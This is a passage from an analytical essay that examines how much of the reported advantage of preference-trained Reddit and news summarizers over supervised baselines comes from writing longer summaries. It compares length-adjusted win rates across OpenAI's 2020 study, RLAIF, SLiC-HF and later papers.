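The baseline's win rate must have risen. For the policy's five-point drop to make up a third of the gap by itself, the gap would have to be 15 points, which would put the 6.7B baseline at 55%. A supervised model twice its size managed only 43%. Suppose the 6.7B baseline also won 43% of the time. The figures would then look roughly like this:

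| | Unadjusted | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B policy against references | 70% | 65% |
| 6.7B baseline against references | 43% | 47% |
| Gap | 27 points | 18 points |

Adjusting for length lowers the policy's score by five points and raises the baseline's by four, closing a third of the gap between them. The policy's adjusted score of 65% better shows whether it summarizes better than the people who wrote the posts, but the one-third reduction in the gap is more useful for judging what preference training added, because the policy started as a copy of the baseline.

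The same assumed figures also allow a rough estimate of how the policy would do directly against the baseline. If a system's results against the references are a fair guide to its results against another system, the policy would win about 76% of comparisons before adjusting for length, and would still win clearly at equal length, with about 68%.

This last calculation assumes, as OpenAI's regression does, that each system has a single strength that doesn't depend on its opponent. The assumption may be wrong if labelers compare two similar summaries differently from two dissimilar ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) re-examines all the comparisons that OpenAI released and sorts them by how closely related the two sources are, from two samples of one policy to a human summary against a model's. It also lets summaries from the same source differ in quality, whereas OpenAI's regression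 has only one term per source.

The baseline was also cheaper to make than the policy. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team couldn't afford to spend as much on good human-written summaries for the baseline to imitate. The baseline learned instead from the summaries people had written of their own posts. Paying for better data of any kind might therefore have closed some of the gap that remains at equal length.

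### The same length, different systems

Stiennon and colleagues also plotted quality against summary length, with a separate line for each system. The 6.7B policy scored higher than the 6.7B baseline and the references at every length they plotted. This supports the regression's main conclusion without assuming that length helps every system equally.

The length adjustment is weaker evidence about the size of the lead, because the two systems may write summaries of the same length for different kinds of posts.

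Huang and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with newer open models, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. Their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the references nearly 80% of the time. Its summaries were longer than the baseline's, so the researchers compared the two at the same ratio of summary length to reference length. The policy did better at every ratio, although its win rate also rose with length.

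In one experiment, OpenAI trained some policies with rescaled rewards, which made the summaries shorter and lowered the policies' overall win rate. At equal lengths, these policies did about as well as the others, so the lower win rate mostly reflected length rather than quality.

### Where did the summaries improve?

The team also had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies beat the supervised baselines on all four, with the largest margin on coverage. Summaries by the 6.7B policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the 6.7B baseline and 23% for the references.

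Longer summaries can be expected to score much higher on coverage. The team didn't adjust these ratings for length, and none of the four scales measured concision, so a longer summary could gain on coverage without being penalized for its extra words. Coverage also closely tracked the overall score across the models, so the jump from 20% to 45% doesn't show an improvement at equal length.

The gain in accuracy is harder to explain by length. The scale capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 if it contained any statement that the post didn't support, even a minor one. Each added statement is another chance to make such a mistake, so longer summaries should tend to score lower, yet the policies' summaries were longer and scored higher.

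The two kinds of improvement can occur together, as in the paper's example of a post by a 20-year-old who wants tips before a first date at the beach. The baseline's summary has 25 words and the 6.7B policy's has 28. The policy's summary mentions that this is the writer's first ever date, that it is tomorrow, that the couple will cycle there and that the writer is nervous and excited. The baseline's omits all of this but mentions that the two met a few days ago. Three extra words can't account for that difference. The policy's summary could still have been shorter, since it ends with "Thanks!"

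In another post, someone forgets to give one employer the schedule from a second job and gets no shifts that week. The baseline's 27-word summary incorrectly states that the writer is scheduled for the wrong week, and it scored 5 for accuracy and 3 overall. The policy's 33-word summary gets this right and scored 7 for accuracy and 5 overall. It also uses four words to describe how badly the writer "screwed up", which adds some feeling but no new fact. If a labeler preferred the policy's summary, the correct fact would probably be the main reason, but a regression could still attribute part of that preference to length.

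Labelers sometimes accepted a loss of accuracy for better coverage. One comparison involved a bride who is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. A 26-word summary covers both the dresses and her unreliable bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. A 14-word summary is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the longer summary and three the shorter. The team hand-picked this example, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

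### Did the policies copy more?

In OpenAI's 2019 project, preference training produced policies that mostly copied whole sentences. To check for this in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared the pairs of neighbouring words in each summary and its post. They found the longest series of pairs that appears in the same order in both, then divided its length by the number of pairs in the summary. A summary made of one copied sentence scores 100%.

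| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised baseline | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3B policy | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7B supervised baseline | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Preference training made the smaller model copy somewhat more and the larger 6.7B model somewhat less, so more copying doesn't explain why the 6.7B model's summaries became more popular.

Copying might have helped the smaller policy a little. When labelers compared two Reddit summaries by the same supervised baseline, they chose the one with more copied wording 58% of the time for the 1.3B model and 56% for the 6.7B model. They chose the longer summary about as often. When both summaries came from the 6.7B policy, they chose the one with more copied wording only 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

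These figures rule out only one change in how the policy compressed posts. The policy could still have learned to pack more facts into each sentence, or to put the request for advice last, where readers of these posts expect it. Such changes may be real improvements, but the length adjustment and the copying measure can't distinguish them from a better choice of facts.

### On news articles, the policy wrote less

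On CNN/DM, the length difference is reversed, with the 6.7B policy's summaries averaging 175 characters and the references 314. The policies had learned to summarize only Reddit posts, and they kept writing short summaries for news articles. Their summaries overlapped so little in length with those of models trained on news that the team considered direct comparisons too difficult and used ratings from 1 to 7 instead. The 6.7B policy's summaries averaged 5.25 and the references 5.54.

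A policy that comes so close with little more than half the length seems likely to win at equal length, and OpenAI reports that it does. Checking this requires knowing how much each system's ratings rise with length, which OpenAI estimated as a gain per 100 characters.

Their own worked example concerns the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. It averages 475 characters and a rating of 6.23, and its ratings rise by 0.34 points per 100 characters. Shortened to the length of the references, it would score

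$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475 - 314}{100} = 5.68$$

This is only slightly above the references' 5.54, so length appears to explain about four-fifths of the baseline's lead. If we instead lengthen the references to 475 characters, their rating rises to only 5.77, at 0.14 per 100 characters. The baseline would still be almost half a point ahead, and length would explain only a third of its lead. Both calculations extrapolate a system's ratings by about 1.4 standard deviations of its own lengths, so neither is clearly more reliable.

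For the 6.7B policy, whose ratings rise by 0.87 per 100 characters, the same method gives

$$5.25 + 0.87 \times \frac{314 - 175}{100} = 6.46$$

That would put it far ahead of the references. But 314 characters is more than four and a half standard deviations (30 characters each) above the policy's average summary length. The policy wrote almost no summaries near that length, so the estimate depends on a trend among short summaries continuing unchanged.

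The linear trend can't continue for long. At 475 characters, the length of the three-sentence baseline, it would give the larger policy a rating of 7.9 on a scale that ends at 7. The line for the 1.3B policy is steeper and would give it a rating of 6.75 at 314 characters. The smaller policy would then beat the larger one, although labelers rated it lower when the two wrote summaries of nearly the same length.

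It is safer to ask what the other systems would score at 175 characters, because most of them vary more in length. The table applies the team's slopes in both directions:

| | Average characters | Rating | Estimate at 175 | Estimate at 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B policy | 175 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.46 |
| Its supervised baseline | 127 | 4.41 | 4.59 | 5.12 |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 | 4.94 | 5.45 |
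| References | 314 | 5.54 | 5.35 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 5.50 | 5.91 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 5.21 | 5.68 |

The policy ranks first at 314 characters but third at 175, behind T5 and the references. The references' lead of 0.1 points is too small to mean much, especially since a straight-line fit may overestimate the scores of very short summaries. But 175 characters is only 1.2 standard deviations below the references' average, so this estimate is much closer to the data than the 6.46. OpenAI's statement that the policy beats the references at equal length depends on the 6.46, the less reliable estimate.

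At both lengths, the policy still beats the supervised model trained on thousands of news summaries, even though the policy was trained on none. This is good evidence that preference training taught the policy something general about summarizing.

These references are also a weak standard to compare against. The team examined 143 comparisons between a reference and the three-sentence baseline. In 20 of them, labelers had preferred the baseline by at least three points. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, often because the writer had assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten included information that wasn't in the article. Extra length doesn't reliably fix either fault, which may be one reason the references' ratings rise so little with length.

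### What if each system has its own length effect?

The references' greater length can't be the only reason why the gain from 100 extra characters differs between systems, because it varied a lot even among models that wrote short summaries:

| | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Preference-trained policy | 1.28 | 0.87 |

The 6.7B supervised baseline wrote the shortest summaries in the table, but its ratings rose less than half as fast with length as the policy's. This doesn't fit the idea that the shortest summaries gain the most from extra length because they have the most left to add.

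The policies may have learned which facts matter, in which case their longer summaries would contain more important facts, while a weaker model's would contain more filler. The policies' shorter summaries may also be mostly the ones that went wrong, which would make length look more valuable than it is. Some of the variation may be noise, since it is hard to estimate a slope from summaries that are nearly all the same length.

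The share of the gain from preference training that can be attributed to length depends on whether the effect of length is estimated from the baseline or the policy. On news articles, the 6.7B policy led its supervised baseline by 0.84 points and wrote 48 more characters. Using the baseline's estimate, the extra characters account for 0.18 points, or 22% of the lead. Using the policy's, they account for 0.42 points, or half. For the 1.3B models, the two estimates are 32% and 60%.

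A regression with a single length term fits one slope for all systems. If that slope were halfway between the two 6.7B slopes, length would explain 36% of the lead on news, close to the "about a third" that OpenAI reported for Reddit posts. The match may be a coincidence, because the two tests used different texts and different kinds of judgement, but it suggests that the Reddit figure could also be the middle of a wide range. If length effects differ as much on Reddit as they do on news, length might explain anywhere from a fifth to half of the policy's lead there, which would leave at least half of it.

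The two ends of that range are reasonable estimates of different things. The lower figure estimates how much the baseline would gain if it wrote as much as the policy does. The higher figure estimates how much the policy would lose if it had to write as little as the baseline. If the policy is better at using extra space, that skill counts as better summarizing under the lower figure and as an effect of length under the higher one.

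*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied OpenAI's method to later summarizers and acknowledges that such an adjustment is imperfect, because it works only if the regression accurately models the relationship between length and preference.

### The comparisons OpenAI released

OpenAI published its data, so researchers can test the single length term. After exclusions, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* uses 177,467 comparisons of summaries from 81 sources, and nearly all the summaries are of Reddit posts. That should be enough to estimate a separate length effect for at least the sources with the most summaries.

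The released comparisons also cover a much wider range of lengths than the final test. Huang and colleagues found summaries of up to 169 tokens among them, though the limit for the references was only 53 by their count. OpenAI fitted its regression to its human comparisons. If those included the very long summaries, they would have influenced the estimated length effect, even though no summary in the final test was nearly that long. Going from 100 tokens to 125 probably helps a summary of a Reddit post less than going from 36 to 45, but the regression treats both as the same 25% increase.

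Preferred summaries were typically only slightly longer than rejected ones. Huang and colleagues report medians of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones, while Park and colleagues report 36 and 34. The medians differ between the two teams, perhaps because they split text into tokens differently or excluded different summaries, but both found a gap of two tokens. This small gap doesn't measure how strongly length affected labelers, because many pairs were close in length, and pairs in which labelers preferred the shorter summary partly offset those in which they preferred the longer one.

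*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from OpenAI's next summarization project, describes length as a significant confounder in the 2020 work. For the new project, the team asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, labelers had to decide which made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect on their judgements of quality, so the team didn't adjust for it.

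With this instruction, labelers make the adjustment themselves and can make it differently for each pair. For the two roommate summaries, they would have to ask whether 45 words could have held more than eight of the ten facts, and whether 25 could have held more than six. That is harder to judge than which summary is better. The lack of a length effect doesn't show that they judged it well, because they could have overcorrected for some summaries and undercorrected for others, with no overall trend.

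## Have later preference-trained summarizers been compared at equal length?

Some have, and they usually still beat their supervised baselines, but by less than when length isn't controlled. In the Google study that reports such comparisons most fully, adjusting for length removed more than half of the lead. Several newer papers on TL;DR report win rates without summary lengths. When researchers compared leading models from early 2026 with human writers, the human summaries were shorter and more informative.

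### Google's test of AI feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google paper, tested whether a language model could replace the people who compare summaries. A large model, PaLM 2 L, wrote an assessment of each of OpenAI's pairs of TL;DR summaries and then chose one summary. On pairs where OpenAI's labelers had been confident, its choices matched theirs 78% of the time. The team trained one reward model on PaLM 2 L's choices and another on the labelers' choices, then used each to train a policy from the same supervised baseline.

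People then ranked the results. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback and 132 from the baseline. The team then adjusted each win rate with a regression on the length ratio, much as OpenAI had done:

| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
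| Feedback from a small AI model against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct AI scores against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct AI scores against feedback from a small AI model | 60% | 56% |

"Direct AI scores" means that a small model rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between.

The human-feedback policy's lead over an even split fell from 23 points to 11, and the AI-feedback policy's from 21 to 9. The lead of OpenAI's 6.7B policy over its own baseline fell less, from 26 points to 18 by the rough estimate in the previous section, although that policy had the larger advantage in length. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 33.0 words per summary for OpenAI's policy and 24.6 for its baseline. That makes the policy's summaries 34% longer, compared with 22% for Google's human-feedback policy. On these figures, a given increase in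 length counted about twice as much with Google's raters as with OpenAI's. The raters may have differed, or Google's longer summaries may also have been better in ways that the regression attributed to length.

The length-adjusted figures aren't very stable. In a separate experiment, Google's team again compared a human-feedback policy with the baseline, and the policy won 74% of the time before the adjustment and 67% after. In the earlier comparison, the adjustment lowered a similar win rate, 73%, to 61%.

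Adjusting for length changed the differences between training methods less than it changed their lead over the baseline. Direct scoring was six points ahead of feedback from a small model both before and after the adjustment. Google's team concluded that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback and that both beat the baseline, and the adjusted figures support this. The team also suggests that, rather than adjusting afterwards, it would be better to add a term to the training loss that pushes all policies toward similar lengths.

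Length mattered less when the same team trained chat models to be helpful. Correcting for length lowered the human-feedback policy's win rate only from 64% to 61%. But on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after this correction.

Some of the extra characters were padding. Both kinds of policy often ended a summary with stray full stops or spaces, which the team removed before raters saw the summaries. Several AI-feedback summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" even though the post did not ask this.

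### A rival method and a replication

Zhao and colleagues trained a summarizer on OpenAI's comparisons without reinforcement learning. Their method, SLiC-HF, raises the probability of the better of two summaries until it exceeds that of the worse one by a set margin. They asked people to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts:

| | Average words | Chosen as best | Average quality | Judged factual |
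|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 27.1 | 13% | 3.17 | 94.2% |
| Supervised baseline | 23.6 | 5% | 3.10 | 94.9% |
| Baseline trained further on its own best summaries | 28.3 | 5% | 3.32 | 94.9% |
| SLiC-HF | 37.5 | 73% | 3.82 | 96.6% |

SLiC-HF's summaries were 59% longer than the baseline's. The researchers plotted quality against length relative to the reference, and SLiC-HF stayed ahead of the other systems. They did not report a length-adjusted win rate for this comparison.

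The system in the third row helps to separate length from quality. To train it, the team generated eight summaries of each post with the baseline, had a model trained on human preferences pick the best one, and fine-tuned the baseline to imitate those picks. The system learned from the same human preferences as SLiC-HF, but its summaries were only 20% longer than the baseline's. Its quality was 0.22 points above the baseline's, compared with 0.72 for SLiC-HF. Length can't explain all of the half-point difference, because imitating good summaries is a weaker form of training than contrasting good ones with bad. Some of the 0.22-point gain may also be due to the extra length.

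Zhao and colleagues also compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's policy, using the summaries OpenAI had released. People preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66% of the time, a statistically significant lead. But those summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words to OpenAI's 33.0, and when the team controlled for length, the two did about equally well. They still list outperforming OpenAI's approach on TL;DR among their contributions. Matching OpenAI's policy at equal length is impressive anyway, since their model had 770 million parameters and OpenAI's had about 6 billion.

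Huang and colleagues trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each four times from different random starting points. In their plot of win rate against relative length, the 6.9B policy was ahead of its baseline at every length ratio, and its win rate rose with length. This happened even though they had instructed the GPT-3.5 judge to mark down irrelevant detail, in a prompt adapted from Rafailov and colleagues' concise version. They leave open whether GPT-3.5 is biased toward length or the longer summaries are better.

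One of their examples shows how both could be true. A 22-year-old who has been with the same girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend. The 1B baseline's 18-word summary mentions only the feelings for the friend. The 1B policy's 31-word summary also includes the five-year relationship, which readers need to understand the problem, and the less useful detail that the poster is "completely lost". A regression on length would not distinguish between these two additions.

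The smallest models didn't always improve. Two of the 1B runs drifted so far from the baseline that GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These policies had started to write whole sentences without spaces. NIST's 2005 word limit counted strings of characters between spaces, so each such sentence would count as one word. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B.

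### Training that makes summaries shorter

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lengthen summaries. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a classifier that estimates whether the source supports the summary. Nobody compares summaries, so this isn't preference training, but the rest of the procedure is much the same, including the penalty for drifting from the supervised baseline.

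They tested it mainly on XSum, whose references are the opening sentences of BBC articles. Those sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Raters answered yes or no to questions about 100 summaries from each system:

| | Supervised baseline | Trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |
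| Supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Salient | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |

The summaries became 18% shorter, and raters found them better at conveying what mattered. The effect on how many of the article's important facts they conveyed is less clear, because Roit and colleagues didn't count those facts. Their "coverage" score rose from 68.9 to 75.0, but it measures the share of a summary's words that also appear in the article, as in *Newsroom*.

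Even a milder version of the training seems to have removed some facts. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed between two stages of training. In 27, the summary had lost a detail, such as a time, a place or a reason. One early summary said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and the later one said only that they had been arrested. In another 13, a broader phrase had replaced a specific one. So the later summaries probably covered fewer details while conveying the main point better.

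Too much of this training produces very short summaries that say little. With a 220-million-parameter model, the policy learned to write summaries half as long as the references, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

On TL;DR, the same method shortened summaries only slightly, from 27.7 tokens to 26.6, while OpenAI's policy averaged 37.1. The classifier labeled 94.6% of OpenAI's summaries as supported by the post, almost the same as the 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' much shorter supervised summaries. The extra words in OpenAI's summaries therefore don't seem to have made them less accurate.

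Preferences can also favour economy if the people or models giving them are asked about it. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs chosen by AI feedback, and varied the kind of feedback. Automatic scores for the results, as percentages, were:

| Feedback used to choose the pairs | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
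| None (the original model) | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| One overall score from a small model | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| One overall score from a large model | 59.5 | 51.4 |
| Separate, detailed scores from the large model | 61.4 | 65.9 |

To give detailed scores, the feedback model checked each summary sentence by sentence and against a list of key facts. Training on these scores made the summarizer include slightly more of those facts and write much more concisely, which is hard to do by adding words. The test probably overstates the benefit, because it measured the same qualities that the feedback had rewarded. Training instead on an overall score from a small model, the kind of feedback most like a simple preference, left conciseness almost unchanged.

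### Is length control now routine?

Evaluations of chat models come close to an equal-length comparison. For example, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure and reports the average answer length.

Recent work on TL;DR is less consistent about reporting length, and two papers give win rates without lengths beside them. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports that PPO beat the supervised model 70.4% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, and 79.2% of the time when the paper's own method was added. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports win rates against the reference summaries of 68.1% for its method, 61.2% for DPO and 57.3% for PPO. If GPT-4 favored longer summaries as strongly as Google's raters seem to have, making the summaries about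 a fifth longer would be enough to raise the win rate from 70.4% to 79.2%.

The choice of judge can affect win rates even more than a length adjustment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) scored the same trained 1B summarizers with three automatic judges. The best method's win rate was 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano, 60.0% with the reward model that had labelled the training data, and 43.7% with Gemma 3 27B.

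Other researchers use partial controls:

- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) caps summaries at 50 tokens, which leaves room for the same growth toward the limit that OpenAI saw.
- *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* relies on a judge prompt that mentions penalties for excess information.
- *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) shows the judge each pair in both orders, which deals with position but not length.
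- *SAW* (2026) gives its judge, a Gemini model, the human reference as well as the post. The top score for quality requires the main point and core entities that the reference mentions, so a summary gains little from details the reference left out. As at DUC, the score then depends on what one writer chose to include.

Developers now more often try to limit summary length during training. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) and *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026), which summarizes dialogue, both include length in the reward. So does *SUMONE* (2026), which condenses an AI agent's past work for later use. Its reward is based on how well another model can use the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the original, minus a penalty for length. These rewards aren't based mainly on people's choices between summaries.

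*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) checked whether a length penalty alone could explain its results. Its summarizer condenses a model's partial reasoning on competition mathematics so that the model can continue from the summary. Training with the full reward improved the model's reasoning, while training with only the length penalty produced short summaries (median 139 tokens) and sharply reduced accuracy. A test like this is easy to add and shows directly that the gain didn't come from the change in length.

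The table below lists the main results since 2020. "None shown" means that no length adjustment appears beside the results. All but the last two comparisons use TL;DR.

| Comparison | Judge | Output length | Raw result | Length-controlled result | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, AI feedback against baseline | People | 164 and 132 characters | 71% | 59% | As good as human feedback |
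| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, human feedback against baseline | People | 161 and 132 characters | 73% | 61% | Still beats the baseline |
| Zhao and colleagues, against three other summaries | People | 37.5 words; baseline 23.6 | Best of four 73% of the time | Ahead in a plot | Clearly preferred |
| Zhao and colleagues, against OpenAI's policy | People | 36.9 and 33.0 words | 66% | About equal | Competitive and simpler |
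| Huang and colleagues, 6.9B policy against references | GPT-3.5 | Longer than the baseline's | Nearly 80% | Ahead of baseline in a plot | Beats the baseline at every length |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO against references | GPT-4 | Not shown | 61% | None shown; prompt asks for concision | At least as good as PPO |
| Park and colleagues, DPO with and without a length term | GPT-4 | Matched averages | – | Close to 15% higher with the term | Quality improves without extra length |
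| Li and colleagues, OTPO against the starting model | GPT-4o | At most 48 words | 8.6 points above the next method | None shown, apart from the limit | Better than other forms of DPO |
| *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment*, against baseline | GPT-4 | Not shown | 79.2%; PPO 70.4% | None shown | Significant improvement |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, against references | GPT-4 | Not shown | 68.1% | None shown | Beats PPO and DPO by a large margin |
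| Roit and colleagues, against baseline, XSum | People | 17.7 and 21.7 tokens | Salient: 78.0% and 61.6% | None shown; the shorter summaries did better | More faithful, salient and concise |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human references against five models | People | References shorter relative to source | 66% to 90% | None shown; the shorter summaries did better | Models are fluent but less informative |

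In every TL;DR comparison judged by people, controlling for length either reduced the preference-trained system's lead or left the size of that lead uncertain. The system did not fall behind its supervised baseline in any of these comparisons.

### Human summaries that say more in less space

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested five leading models from early 2026 on harder material than Reddit posts: Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as science news, sets of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Raters preferred the human references, which were shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries on all five datasets. If the raters favored longer summaries, that worked against the human writers, so adjusting for length would probably increase their lead.

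The human summaries also had more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more modifiers per noun, while the models' summaries followed the order of the source more closely. The human summaries may have conveyed more in less space because they packed information into complex sentences, which may also be why raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Although the models' summaries were longer, raters saw no significant difference in conciseness between the human summaries and those of four of the five models.

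Some of what made the human summaries informative wasn't in the source. When the researchers checked claims in the science news against only the original papers, the papers supported 69% of the human writers' claims and 72% to 75% of the models'. The human writers had added background for general readers, which the models' prompt also allowed. On the other four datasets, where the prompts forbade outside information, the share of claims supported by the source was about six percentage points higher for the human writers than for the models.

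The references in this study were also much harder to beat than those in TL;DR, where Google's policies won about 80% of the time. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also recruited 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI, with up to two hours for each. These summaries had a larger lead in informativeness than the original references on every dataset. On science news, for example, the lead was 0.43 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.34 for the original references.

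All five models are general-purpose systems, and the study has no supervised baselines, so we can't tell from it what preference training added. The models also fell further behind human writers as sources got longer. When language models judged the science news, human writers led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 on the longest third. Reddit posts are far shorter than any of these papers, so a good result on TL;DR may be weak evidence of how well a model summarizes a long document.

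## Would the shared-task controls change the conclusions?

Most of the shared-task controls would leave preference training ahead of supervised training, though some would shrink the lead and one could reverse it. A hard length limit would not change OpenAI's 2020 results on Reddit posts. A bonus for brevity would cut the preference-trained model's lead, and the more brevity counted, the larger the cut would be. The controls most threaten the claim that a small preference-trained model beats a much larger supervised one, because about half of that lead disappears at equal length.

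The table applies each rule to the 6.7B policy and its supervised baseline on TL;DR.

| Rule | What it would do | Likely verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, no brevity bonus | Cut off text past 48 tokens | The ranking stands | A baseline trained to fill the limit |
| Length-adjusted coverage | Reward the baseline for stopping sooner | A smaller lead, reversed if brevity counts for enough | Coverage scored fact by fact |
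| Several target lengths | Rank the systems separately at each length | None yet | Summaries written to set lengths |
| A reader's task | Measure what people can do after reading | Policy probably ahead, by an unknown amount at equal length | Any such test |
| Same compression rate, or shorter and at least as good | Bar the raw win rates | The length-matched lead stands | Summaries that really are the same length |
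| Normalization by a random summarizer | Divide each score by that of random sentences of the same length | Probably reversed for ROUGE, unchanged for human ratings | Human ratings of random sentences |

### A hard limit

OpenAI asked for the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, and its policy never exceeded that limit. Cutting summaries at the limit, as in TAC 2008, would therefore have left them all intact. TAC also gave no credit for stopping early, so using the full allowance is legitimate and the published ranking would not change.

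A hard length limit shows which of the two finished summarizers is better, but not how much of the difference comes from the training method. TAC teams knew the limit in advance, so a team whose supervised summarizer averaged 25 words, with room for over 40, would have retrained it on the longest references. OpenAI's baseline imitated references of every length from 24 to 48 tokens, and nothing in its training rewarded it for using the full length allowed.

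The 48-token limit would affect some later systems more. Shen and colleagues' policy without a drift penalty averaged 220 tokens, so the limit would cut more than three-quarters of an average-length summary.

On news articles, a hard length limit would work against OpenAI's policy. DUC 2004 allowed 665 characters for its longer summaries, and the average output of every system OpenAI tested fits within that. The comparison would therefore rest on ratings unadjusted for length, and the 6.7B policy scores 5.25 against 5.54 for the references. The policy's average summary would leave almost three-quarters of the limit unused.

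### A bonus for brevity

Length-adjusted coverage gave one-third of the score to brevity. If brevity instead has a weight of *w*, and both summaries are within the target length, the policy's lead becomes

$$(1-w)\,(c_P - c_B) \;-\; w\,\frac{n_P - n_B}{T}$$

Here *c* is coverage on a scale from 0 to 1, *n* is length, *T* is the target, and *P* and *B* stand for the policy and the baseline.

Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 33.0 words for OpenAI's policy and 24.6 for its baseline. The 48-token limit allows about 43 words of this kind of text, so the baseline's advantage in brevity is 8.4/43, or 0.195. The policy's advantage in coverage is harder to quantify because labelers rated coverage from 1 to 7 instead of counting facts. As an illustration, if it equaled the policy's lead in overall quality on news articles, which was 0.84 points out of a possible 6, it would be 0.14.

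| Weight on brevity | Policy's lead | Coverage lead needed to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.106 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.073 | 0.05 |
| One-third, as in DUC 2002 | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| 50% | −0.028 | 0.20 |

Under the 2002 formula, the policy would stay ahead but keep only a fifth of its lead. The ranking would reverse if brevity made up more than about 42% of the score. It would also reverse at the 2002 weight if the true coverage lead were below 0.10, or about 0.6 points on the labelers' scale. Over and Liggett thought the right weight depended on the application, so using the formula to settle the ranking requires deciding what the summaries are for.

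The effect also varies a lot between posts. OpenAI published ratings for summaries of three Reddit posts, and the table applies the 2002 formula to them:

| Post | Policy | Baseline | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed week of shifts | 33 words, coverage 6 of 7 | 27 words, coverage 3 | 0.63 and 0.35 |
| An uncertain new relationship | 42 words, coverage 7 | 17 words, coverage 2 | 0.67 and 0.31 |
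| A boyfriend who plays video games all day | 27 words, coverage 7 | 18 words, coverage 7 | 0.79 and 0.86 |

In the second post, an 18-year-old has been on three dates and wonders whether he needs to ask if they are a couple. The baseline only repeats the post's title, which says he doesn't know how to read the relationship. No reasonable brevity bonus would put that summary ahead. In the third post, both summaries got top marks for coverage and overall quality, and the baseline's was nine words shorter, so a brevity bonus would rightly rank it higher. Three posts can't show how common each case is, but the extra length in these summaries sometimes carried the whole point of the post and sometimes added nothing.

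The DUC 2003 results suggest that large leads survive this kind of adjustment. For summaries of articles about a single event, Radev and colleagues list an adjusted score of 0.25 for the lowest-scoring human writer and 0.19 for the best system. Smaller leads didn't always survive. After adjustment, one system with a coverage of 0.24 fell just behind another with 0.19. We would need the missing coverage scores to tell whether the policy's lead over its baseline is similarly large.

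On news, a brevity bonus would help the policy. The next table again uses overall ratings in place of coverage, with a target of 665 characters:

| | Average characters | Rating | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 0.72 |
| 6.7B policy | 175 | 5.25 | 0.72 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.68 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.68 |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 | 0.67 |
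| 6.7B supervised baseline | 127 | 4.41 | 0.65 |

The policy moves from fifth place to a near-tie for first. It had learned to write up to a limit meant for Reddit posts, which is short for a news article. The same bonus would therefore make the policy look worse on one dataset and better on the other, without any change in how well it summarizes.

### Several target lengths

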